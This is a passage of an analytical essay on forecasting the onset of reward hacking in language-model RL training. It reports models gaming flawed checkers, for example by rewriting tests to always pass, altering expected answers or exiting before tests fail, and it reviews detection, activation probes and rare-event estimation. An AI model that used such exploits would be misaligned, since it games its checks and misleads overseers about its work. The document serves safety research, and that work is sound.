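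The two models also cheated in different ways. In all of its exploits, Qwen2.5-3B changed the target number to match an expression it could write and left the test alone. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test with one that always passes. A detector written only for the smaller model's exploit would have recorded a hack rate of almost zero in the larger model, however many problems the larger model cheated on.

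### Exploitation that did not arrive

Forecasts can also fail in the other direction. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, wanted a model that would learn to exploit its reward, so that the group could study how to detect and prevent this. *Investigating reward hacking* describes the roughly 750 coding problems the group built, with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checking program. The exploits ranged from adding a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computed the expected answers. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

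EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings, and tried both single answers and repeated attempts with feedback. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI had expected the behavior to appear more easily, so its informal forecast failed.

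EleutherAI's measure of hacking also overstated it. The measure was the difference between the scores from a flawed checker and a secure one, and it rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Part of that rise came from honest solutions with bugs that the flawed checker missed, so extrapolating the difference would have forecast ordinary mistakes along with exploits. The group also could not produce high hack rates in any run it could afford, so a later onset remains possible.

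To find out why, the group fine-tuned four models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to find exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%.

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does under the training prompt. Testing a model by asking it for exploits shows whether it can find them, which is useful for finding holes in a checker, but is weak evidence of how often it will try them unasked. Two models with the same score on such a test could therefore start exploiting at very different steps, or one might never start. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models learned so slowly because they don't readily carry a habit of exploiting from one problem to another.

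That explanation calls for caution, because Qwen3-4B reliably learns the LeetCode exploit. The two environments reward different things. Rewriting run_tests() works on every LeetCode problem, so each success makes the same trick more likely on the others. In EleutherAI's set, a trick that defeats one checker often fails against the next, so any single exploit may earn too little reward to spread. If so, a forecast from a pilot with one easy loophole would put the onset too early for a full run with many different loopholes, even within the same model family.

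EleutherAI had compared how often the two model families exploited test problems before and after fine-tuning, but not how they behaved under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS-20B, which the group named as its next step, would test its explanation.

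## Why do sudden exploit onsets resist curve fitting?

EleutherAI's models hardly learned to exploit their checkers, while models trained on the LeetCode loophole went from almost no exploits to more exploits than correct answers in about 100 steps. Both outcomes make more sense if we split onset into two stages. In the discovery stage, the model rarely or never samples the exploit, so training barely reinforces it. In the growth stage, the model samples the exploit at nearly every step, and the reward makes it more common. A fitted curve can help predict growth but not discovery.

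The calculations below use a simple illustrative model that doesn't come from a published study. In this model, the exploit is a single behavior that the policy produces with probability p on each output.

### How fast an exploit grows

The natural scale for growth is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This is zero when p is one half, about −4.6 at 1% and about −6.9 at 0.1%. Suppose that training raises the log-odds of the exploit by a constant amount s at every step. Starting from baseline rate p, the hack rate then reaches one half after

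ln((1 − p)/p) / s steps.

If the log-odds of hacking grow by s = 0.2 per step from a baseline rate of 0.1%, the hack rate reaches 50% after about 35 steps. This steady growth looks sudden when the hack rate itself is plotted. The rate is 1.8% twenty steps before the halfway point, 12% ten steps before, and 88% ten steps after.

If each step produces N outputs, the exploit appears about once per step when its rate p is near 1/N. The rate then takes about ln(N)/s more steps to reach one half, which is 28 steps for N = 256 and s = 0.2. This warning time doesn't depend on the baseline rate, so it is equally short after 50 clean steps or 5,000. At the same s, sampling four times as many outputs per step adds only about seven steps.

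### A test with planted words

Prime Intellect's experiments of May 2026 allow a rough test of this formula. Each run trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps with a batch of 128 answers. The prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and a hidden bonus rewarded one arbitrary word, which was different in each run. The last two columns of the table show predictions from two growth laws, both adjusted to match the run that rewarded "midnight" exactly.

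| Word | Baseline rate | Measured steps to 50% | Predicted, constant s | Predicted, s proportional to p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 165 |

Prime Intellect found that, above a baseline exploit rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate brings onset roughly 3 to 5 steps earlier. A doubling adds about 0.69 to the log-odds when the rate p is small, so the log-odds rise by s, between 0.14 and 0.23, per step. A rate of 1 in 128 is seven doublings away from certainty, or ln(128) ≈ 4.9 in log-odds, which gives a warning of about 21 to 35 steps.

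Prime Intellect measured the actual ramp in a separate experiment with the word "silver" and writing tasks that had checkable rules. The share of answers containing "silver" rose from near zero to about one half over roughly 20 steps. That is close to the low end of the prediction, and the share had probably already passed 1/128 by the time it was visibly above zero on a chart. The agreement is loose because the word and the tasks were different.

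The constant-s formula fails for the rarer words. "Ocean" and "copper" took nearly twice as long as it predicts, and "Tuesday" took more than three times as long. With s fitted to the two more common words, the formula predicts that "Tuesday" would appear in half the stories by step 28. Prime Intellect describes the relation between baseline rate and onset as flattening below 1%. This fits "ocean" and "copper" but not "Tuesday", which had half the baseline rate of "copper" and took more than twice as many steps to reach onset.

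### Why rare exploits grow more slowly

The mathematics of the training update suggests why s shrinks when p is small. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how one sampled answer changes the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. If the model samples answer c, with probability P_c and advantage A (its reward compared with the average), and the learning rate is η, the updates are

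change in the logit of c = η(1 − P_c)A

change in the logit of any other answer o = −ηP_o A.

When the model samples a rare answer, that answer's logit gets a nearly full-sized push, because 1 − P_c is close to 1. But the model samples the answer only a fraction P_c of the time, so the average push on its logit is proportional to P_c. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the same expression for the exact gradient, the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

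With only two possible answers, one honest and one an exploit, the log-odds of the exploit rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the exploit's probability, so growth starts very slowly and then accelerates sharply. The last column of the table shows that this law errs in the other direction. It predicts onsets that are too late for "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday" and too early for "forgotten".

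The measured onsets of the rare words lie between the two laws. Li's formulas describe the algorithm's target change to the logits, but a real network changes shared weights, so reinforcing one story can also make similar stories more likely. Forecasters therefore have no reliable formula for predicting the onset of a rare exploit from that of a common one.

Noisy baseline rates also make curve fitting harder. All six are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that Prime Intellect estimated them from 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%, so these counts are too small to rank the three words by true rate.

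A lower true rate could explain the delay for "Tuesday", mainly because the word would take longer to be sampled for the first time. At the measured rate of 0.16%, it should appear within about six steps, but at 0.004% the average wait is about 200 steps. The constant-s formula gives only about 45 steps even at 0.004%.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. The rarest word in its table appeared about once in 640 stories from the untrained model, so a 100-step run with 12,800 answers would produce it about 20 times even without amplification. The experiments don't test much rarer exploits, such as one with a rate of one in a million, which would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in such a run.

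### What changes the growth rate

Even with a known baseline rate, the growth rate s depends on what other reward the model can earn. Prime Intellect kept the model, prompts and hidden bonus for "silver" the same across training runs and changed only how it scored the visible task, which had rules such as "do not use any commas" and "exactly 5 sentences".

| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during the run | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
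|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | 0.72 rising to 0.90 | 77 |

The baseline rate was the same in every row because the prompts and the initial model were the same, so the differences come from training. The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. The gap between 38 and 77 steps means that the log-odds grew twice as fast on average in the faster case. Smaller gaps, such as 47 against 51, could easily be noise, because Deng and colleagues saw large differences between repeated runs of the same recipe.

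Honest reward can slow an exploit because many versions of GRPO divide each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 earns a bonus of 0.3 for an exploit. If the answers are otherwise equal, its normalized advantage is about 3.9. If the honest scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, its expected normalized advantage falls to about 0.9, because the bonus is now a small part of the differences within the group. Prime Intellect gives a similar explanation, in which the visible and hidden rewards compete for a limited training signal.

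So s can change during a run. A pilot that stops while the model is still improving at the task may measure slow exploit growth, or none. When legitimate progress on the task stalls later in the full run, the same exploit could grow twice as fast. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that exploits returned sooner when fewer correct answers contributed to each update.

Attempts to discourage an exploit can also make it start earlier. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which made "silver" incompatible with the visible task. The model adopted the word more readily, because the rule also limited how much visible reward it could earn. In another test, a system message told the 1B model not to write about metals. The word took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without the message. In a 3B model, it took off at step 53 with the message and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests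 that mentioning metals makes the model more likely to come up with "silver", which would raise the exploit's baseline rate.

The variance of the hidden reward within each group of answers does not give early warning of an exploit. Prime Intellect tracked this variance and found that it peaked within 0 to 2 steps of take-off in every run that hacked. At the peak, between 34% and 58% of answers contained "silver". This is expected because a yes-or-no reward earned by a share h of answers has variance h(1 − h), which is highest when h is one half. The variance therefore peaks as the exploit takes over, and rises beforehand only because the hack rate is already rising.

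### How long discovery takes

The model has to sample the exploit before growth can begin. If each output has probability p of containing the exploit and each step produces N outputs, the average wait for the first exploit is about 1/(Np) steps. With N = 256 and p = one in a million, this is about 3,900 steps.

The wait also varies widely between identical runs, with a standard deviation as large as its average. One run in ten would find the exploit within about 410 steps, and another one in ten would still not have found it after about 9,000. If p stays the same, a run that has gone 3,000 steps without finding the exploit still has an average of 3,900 to go, so a longer wait doesn't mean that discovery is getting closer.

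A model rarely completes the discovery stage after sampling an exploit only once. Suppose that each sampled exploit multiplies its own odds by e, about 2.7. If the odds start at one in a million, the average gaps between sightings would be about 3,900, 1,400, 530, 190, 72, 26 and 10 steps. The exploit would look like a fluke for thousands of steps and then appear in almost every batch. Because the gaps can shrink this way, an early exploit in a training log deserves attention even if it is the only one.

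The wait is inversely proportional to N, the number of outputs per step, while the warning grows only with the logarithm of N. This probably contributes to Deng and colleagues' finding that sampling more answers per prompt can make onset earlier.

### What a clean pilot rules out

Suppose that the average wait is W steps and a pilot of T steps samples no exploit. The chance of such a clean pilot is about

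e^(−T/W).

If an exploit that hasn't started yet has the same small chance of starting at every step, and the average wait is W steps, then the probability of seeing no exploit in a pilot of T steps is about e^(-T/W). This probability drops below 5% when T/W is more than ln 20, or about 3. So a pilot with no exploit rules out, at 95% confidence, only average waits shorter than T/3. It is compatible with any longer wait, and with the exploit not existing at all.

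A 300-step pilot with no exploits therefore rules out average waits below 100 steps. But if the developer is planning a 1,000-step run and the true average wait is 1,000 steps, the pilot would show no exploits 74% of the time, and the full run would sample the exploit 63% of the time. For 95% confidence that the full run has at most a 10% chance of sampling the exploit, the developer would need an exploit-free pilot about 28 times as long as the full run. At 256 outputs a step, that means about 7.3 million outputs without an exploit. Sampling them from the initial model without training it would take less compute, and there are ways to estimate rates that are too low to sample directly, but ordinary pilot runs are far too short.

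The bound also assumes that p stays constant, which it doesn't. A clean pilot bounds only the average value of p during the pilot.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, showed how much p can rise, though for an honest skill rather than an exploit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles written in an invented language. The initial model never solved a test puzzle in 128 attempts. When only complete solutions earned reward, the model did not improve, because every answer scored the same. They then rewarded partial credit for about 100 steps. Complete solutions still made up less than 0.01% of answers when they switched back to rewarding only those. The share stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

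Anyone forecasting from a pilot that used the all-or-nothing reward from the start would have predicted failure, however long the pilot ran. Training on a different reward first brought the model to a point where it could occasionally succeed. An exploit could become reachable in the same way. For instance, a model that learns to write careful tests for legitimate purposes is then much closer to writing a test that always passes.

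Training can also make an unsampled exploit rarer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied correct but unusual solutions, and their argument also covers any exploit that earns full reward, since the algorithm sees only the score. Suppose that a fraction μ of answers to a prompt earn full reward and a fraction τ of all answers earn it through the rare route. A group of G answers changes the policy only if it contains both successes and failures. The chance that it does so without including the rare route is

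(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G.

If a model exploits its reward in 0.1% of its answers to a prompt, solves the prompt as intended in 30%, and trains on groups of 16 answers, about 98% of updates on that prompt strengthen common solutions without sampling the exploit. Because probabilities must add up to 1, making the sampled answers more likely usually makes the others less likely. In the LLM experiments of Plyusov and colleagues, training with groups of eight rather than two made a model more likely to solve a competition problem in one attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

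Honest training can therefore make an exploit less likely, perhaps so unlikely that it never appears during the run. It can also make the exploit more likely, as partial credit did for the puzzles. A pilot with no exploits doesn't show which is happening.

### Why the smooth curves contain no information about an unseen exploit

If two training runs start with the same model and random seed, in environments that are identical except that one contains a loophole, every output, reward and update is the same in both runs until the model first samples the exploit. The proxy reward, gold reward and KL distance are therefore also the same at every step before then.

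If two runs produce identical measurements, any curve fitted to them, including the laws of Gao and colleagues, will have the same constants and give the same forecast for both runs. That forecast can be right for one run and badly wrong for the other, and better data or a better formula can't fix this.

The oscillator model of Ghosh and colleagues has the same limitation, because its coefficients are approximations that hold only near the level where average reward settles. For example, if a model solving problems honestly is heading for a pass rate of 65%, its approach to that level gives no sign that an exploit could reach 100%.

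The gold curve is a poor warning signal for some time after the exploit appears. Suppose the honest pass rate is 50%, exploits score zero on the gold measure, and the developer scores 256 answers at each step. The average gold score has a standard error of about 3 points, so exploits must reach 12.5% of outputs before they lower it by two standard errors. With s = 0.2, exploits will make up half the outputs about 10 steps later. A developer with a detector who starts counting when exploits are 1/256 of outputs would have about 28 steps before that point.

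Once exploits appear regularly, a fitted curve becomes useful. Suppose the developer counts exploits for ten steps after the hack rate reaches one in 256. The rate is then about 3%. If the log-odds grow steadily, the developer can estimate the growth rate s from these counts as about 0.20 ± 0.06. The hack rate should then reach one half in roughly 13 to 25 more steps, with a best estimate of 18. This is a reasonable forecast, and the developer could save a checkpoint and pause the run, but about a third of the time between one in 256 and one half has already passed.

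### Does the abruptness come from the choice of metric?

A critic could object that these onsets are only sudden because of how researchers measure them. The objection comes from a debate about emergent abilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric produces many of these jumps.

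Suppose a model has to get five digits right to score a point, and its chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly from 30% to 60% to 90%. Its chance of a completely correct answer goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong digits, and the jumps became smooth improvement. When they tested the models on more problems, even the smaller models scored above chance, which earlier tests had been too small to detect. On a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

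They did not claim that real jumps never happen, and later studies reported some that persist under smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models at different stages of pretraining on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the models' general prediction error fell to a certain threshold. The probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, also started to improve only at that threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always reflect better performance on the task.

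*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition and differed only in random seed. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the model's worst error on any single token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including KL divergence and average word length, changed abruptly at the same time. These findings make it unlikely that the choice of metric explains every jump, but they concern skills and language statistics, not exploits that reinforcement learning amplifies.

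For the growth stage, the objection is largely right. A hack rate that seems to explode is a straight line in log-odds if s is constant, and the early part of that line, from 0.4% to 4%, is easy to miss on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. A developer who plots log-odds will notice the rise sooner and extrapolate it better. But plotting log-odds doesn't slow the exploit. If it goes from one output in 256 to half of them in 28 steps, the developer still has only those 28 steps to respond, and the problem is still the share of bad outputs, however it is plotted.

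The log-odds scale doesn't help with the discovery stage, because a pilot with no exploits has an estimated rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers have to substitute a small positive number, as Deng and colleagues do for behaviors they never observed in the initial model's answers. With s = 0.2, substituting one in a million instead of one in ten thousand delays the predicted onset by 23 steps, and the pilot contains no evidence for either choice.

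Schaeffer and colleagues' other remedy, collecting more data, does apply to exploits, since a test with n samples can't measure rates much below 1/n. But it would require the millions of clean outputs in the calculation above.

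## Can anything measured early in a run warn of exploitation that is not yet visible?

Reward and KL distance give no sign of an exploit that the model has never sampled, and the variance of a hidden reward peaks only when use of the exploit is already rising quickly. But researchers have also questioned saved checkpoints about known exploits to see how well the model understands its tests, and have tried to calculate how often a checkpoint would produce an exploit too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

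### What a model learns about its tests before it cheats

Beigi and colleagues reason that before a model can cheat reliably, it must be able to judge whether a program solves the task, predict whether flawed tests will accept that program, and identify the trick that lets a wrong program pass. They looked for these abilities throughout a GRPO run that trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on 3,200 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests dataset. The reward was the fraction of tests a program passed, and the tests were flawed. A program could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by exiting before the tests could fail, or by adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

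They measured the abilities in three ways. In the simplest, two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning the model wrote while solving training problems and graded it from 0 to 5 for each ability.

They also showed each checkpoint a problem and a finished solution, and asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether some concrete trick would let it pass despite being wrong. The problems and solutions stayed the same throughout training, so any change in the answers had to come from a change in the model. The same two judges graded the answers. About a third of the tricks that the model could describe when asked were missing from its written reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

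Finally, they examined the model's activations, the numbers inside the network, after it had read a question but before it began to answer. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations before low-graded answers from the average before high-graded ones. This gave a direction in activation space, and they measured how far each checkpoint's activations lay along it. Removing all three directions from the trained model cut its hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed its coding accuracy (0.61 to 0.59), which suggests that the directions play some part in the cheating.

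The activation measure rose 4 to 7 steps before the answers to direct questions did. But Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions at step 200, when the model was already cheating often, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer couldn't do this in a first run and would have to use directions from a finished one. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026), the activation signal often appears early in a single answer, but the models had already learned to hack.

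### What a pilot stopped at step 100 would have shown

| Event in the main run | Step |
|---|---|
| Measure of judging correctness passes 0.25 | 27 |
| Measure of predicting the tests' verdict passes 0.25 | 47 |
| Gold pass rate peaks at 0.49 | about 100 |
| Measure of describing exploits passes 0.25 | 103 |
| Combined score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Hack rate reaches 25% at two checks in a row | 164 |

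By the end of the run, the proxy pass rate had risen to 0.86, the gold pass rate had fallen to 0.12 and the hack rate was near 65%. A pilot stopped at step 100 would have ended with gold reward at its highest, so there would have been no decline to fit a curve to. The hack rate would still have been low, since it rose mainly over the last 60 steps.

The developer would have learned more from the direct questions. At step 100 the model was already good at judging correctness and predicting the tests' verdict, and was about to become good at describing exploits. But a model that trains honestly should also learn to tell correct programs from wrong ones, and Beigi and colleagues describe these abilities as dual-use. The ability most specific to cheating passed its threshold about when gold reward peaked, and the combined score of all three passed its threshold about 24 steps later. The combined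 score therefore gave 40 steps of warning before frequent hacking, but none before the gold peak.

### From a score to a number of steps

The combined score is the share of exploit programs in a fixed set for which the checkpoint's answers earn a grade of 4 or 5 on all three abilities. Each program passes at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of the complete ones. A score of 0.35 means the model can clearly explain 35% of the exploits, including why they are wrong and why the tests accept them.

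Beigi and colleagues compared the score at each checkpoint with the hack rate some steps later. At a score of about 0.55, the run reached onset (a sustained hack rate of 25%) within about 20 steps. At 0.35 it took about 40 steps, and at 0.15 more than 60.

The score and the hack rate both rise during training, so the score might only repeat what the hack rate already shows. To check this, researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

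| Combined score now | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now 5% to 15% | Hack rate now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

In each column, checkpoints with higher scores hacked more later. High-scoring checkpoints that at first hacked less than 5% of the time later hacked 37% of the time, more than low-scoring checkpoints that started at 15% to 30%.

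The table controls for the current hack rate, but not for how fast it is growing. A hack rate that goes from 3% to 37% in 20 steps rises by about 0.15 per step in log-odds, which is within the range that fits Prime Intellect's planted words. A developer who had counted exploits at several checkpoints and extrapolated the trend might have made the same forecast without asking the model anything. The score would be more valuable at checkpoints that have produced no exploits, but the first column combines those with checkpoints where exploits were already spreading.

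### Where the score could mislead

The forecast reaches only tens of steps ahead. Beigi and colleagues also give 0.15, the score that corresponds to "more than 60 steps", as the honest baseline, so it doesn't distinguish a model that will cheat 70 steps later from one that never will. A single pilot couldn't provide the forecast for a run of thousands of steps, so a developer would have to repeat the questions every 20 steps or so.

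The number of steps also depends on the loophole staying open. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they rewarded one copy with the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. Its combined score, however, stayed near 0.73, and a developer who relied on that score would have expected heavy hacking within 20 steps. The score measures whether the model can exploit flawed tests, and a model can keep that ability without using it.

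After 80 steps on the complete tests, Beigi and colleagues switched the model back to the flawed ones, and it reached onset in 22 steps instead of the original 164. One can therefore infer little from a low hack rate in a pilot with good tests if the model learned to cheat in an earlier stage of training. These copies all started from a model that was already hacking, so the results don't show whether honest training from the beginning would also raise the score and cause false alarms.

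A more basic limit is that the developer needs examples of exploits to ask about. A developer who has a program that defeats the tests can often repair the tests instead. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the third, and the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before the model started using it heavily. This result is useful for known loopholes that can't easily be closed, but it doesn't show what the score would do if the model found a loophole that nobody had thought of.

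The grading adds some error. For answers to the direct questions, the judges agreed with human graders on whether a grade was at least 4 in 94%, 93% and 91% of cases for the three abilities. If the errors were independent, all three grades would be right for about 80% of answers. Random errors mostly average out over many programs, but judges that were consistently too generous would raise the score and make the predicted onset earlier.

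Beigi and colleagues call the threshold of 0.35 descriptive, and say that nearby values give the same order of events. They repeated the training with other models, but compared only final scores and hack rates. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, and the 7-billion version with 0.62 and 48%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest score, 0.82, but its hack rate was also 48%, while the main model scored 0.78 and had a hack rate of 65%. The same threshold may therefore not suit every model. All these runs used the same problems and loopholes, so there is no evidence yet that a score of 0.35 would give 40 steps of warning in an unseen environment.

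### Estimating the rate of an exploit that is too rare to sample

Ruling out a rare exploit by ordinary sampling can take millions of outputs. Importance sampling needs fewer because it samples from a source that produces the exploit more often, then corrects for the difference.

Suppose that a model opens its reasoning with "I could just fool the checker" once in a million answers, and that it goes on to exploit the checker in 4% of those cases. This route contributes an exploit rate of 4 in 100 million. Now suppose that a second model writes the same opening in one answer out of ten. A developer can sample openings from the second model, let the first model finish the answers, and multiply each resulting exploit by 0.000001/0.1, the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the opening. About one finished answer in 250 is then an exploit, so a few thousand answers are enough for a rough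 estimate of this route's contribution. In general,

estimated exploit rate = average over sampled openings y of E(y) · p(y)/q(y),

where E(y) is 1 if the finished answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability of the opening under the model being studied, and q(y) is its probability under the second model.

EleutherAI tried this on coding problems with deliberately flawed checkers, which it had built for earlier experiments. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on written examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning was cheaper and gave a predictable learning curve, and because its reinforcement-learning software had trouble with the model. It then estimated how often saved checkpoints would use kinds of exploit that the examples did not include.

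The openings came from a "donor", another copy of GPT-OSS-20B that EleutherAI fine-tuned on exploit solutions without any reasoning. When the donor wrote out its reasoning, it still produced exploits about 34% of the time, and the reasoning usually stated the plan. EleutherAI placed the first words of this reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning, a technique called prefilling, and let the studied model continue. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor were typically about 440,000 times as probable under the studied model as openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet's openings.

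EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates that it measured by sampling thousands of ordinary answers.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate rose by half. At checkpoint 76, the estimate exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates came close only when exploits were common enough to count directly. A developer who used an early estimate to certify that the run was safe would have been badly wrong.

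Most of the underestimate comes from exploits that the donor's openings rarely lead to. If the donor almost never writes an opening that the studied model often follows to an exploit, a small sample will probably miss it and give too low an estimate. When the opening does appear, its weight is huge and the estimate jumps. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage.

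EleutherAI's donor missed exploits that looked accidental, because its openings all led toward deliberate cheating. Of 56 exploits that EleutherAI inspected at checkpoint 15, 62.5% came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass", and the code happened to defeat the checker. At checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits were like this.

At step 40 of a run by Beigi and colleagues, the model's reasoning defended 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the output was wrong. If a model's first exploits are honest mistakes that happen to earn reward, a test for deliberate cheating may miss them, even though training is already making them more common.

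### Ranking the exploits that will emerge

EleutherAI also tested whether the trend in its estimates could show which kinds of exploit would emerge, even if the estimates themselves were far too low. It used the slope over the first two or three checkpoints to predict which kinds would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. It scored each method by the chance that a kind that emerged ranked above one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The donor method scored 90% with two checkpoints and 100% with three. Openings from a donor of a different model family scored 63% and 82%, and Claude's openings did no better than guessing.

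A perfect ranking of EleutherAI's cases is less impressive because most of it requires only telling two models apart. EleutherAI ranked eight kinds of exploit in each of two models, one fine-tuned on exploits and one on ordinary material. Six exploits emerged, all in the first model. The ten cases where no exploit emerged include all eight from the second model. Comparing each of the six with each of the ten gives 60 pairs, and telling the models apart is enough to rank 48 of them correctly. Guessing on the other 12 would bring the expected score to 54 out of 60, or 90%, which is what the donor method achieved with two checkpoints.

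With three checkpoints, the method also ranked the remaining 12 pairs correctly. A random order of the first model's eight kinds of exploit would do this one time in 28. The result is some evidence that the method works, but it is based on only two kinds that failed to emerge.

EleutherAI doubts that the result carries over to real reinforcement learning, for similar reasons. A developer watching one run has to predict which exploits will emerge from it, and the model may find exploits that the developer isn't monitoring. The training examples and the test exploits were also alike in style and format, which probably made the two models easier to tell apart than two outcomes of a real run would be. Reinforcement learning also reinforces only the exploits that the model happens to sample, while fine-tuning gives the model examples of exploits from the first step.

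Better estimators of rare events have appeared since, but they have been tried on models whose weights stay fixed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shift a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, and can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They train the copy on a signal that rises as the output gets closer to the event, so they don't need an example of the event to start. For an exploit, someone would have to write that signal, which again requires knowing what the exploit looks like. The copy would also need retraining at later checkpoints as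 the model changed.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that methods that search for inputs that trigger a rare output often find none when the output is rare enough, and so estimate its probability as exactly zero. A developer could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the model never produces the output.

### Forecasting rare behavior from a small sample

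Another approach is to extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to producing the behavior. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to predict whether a model would do something dangerous over many more queries. For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model's answer shows the behavior (the "elicitation probability") and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

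Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability p of 1% and the tenth riskiest has 0.1%. Then −ln p is 4.6 for the riskiest and 6.9 for the tenth riskiest, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the riskiest query's −ln p by about two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.05, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 13%.

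Jones and colleagues tested forecasts like this on Claude models, using queries that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and target size, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

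This works because the model doesn't change as it answers queries, and because the later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Training breaks the first assumption, since every rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. A policy that exploits its reward in one answer out of 256 would produce about 28 exploits over 28 steps of 256 answers if it stayed fixed, but about 900 if its log-odds of exploiting rose by 0.2 per step. Predicting the larger number requires a model of how training changes the policy, and Deng and colleagues simulate those changes before the run begins.

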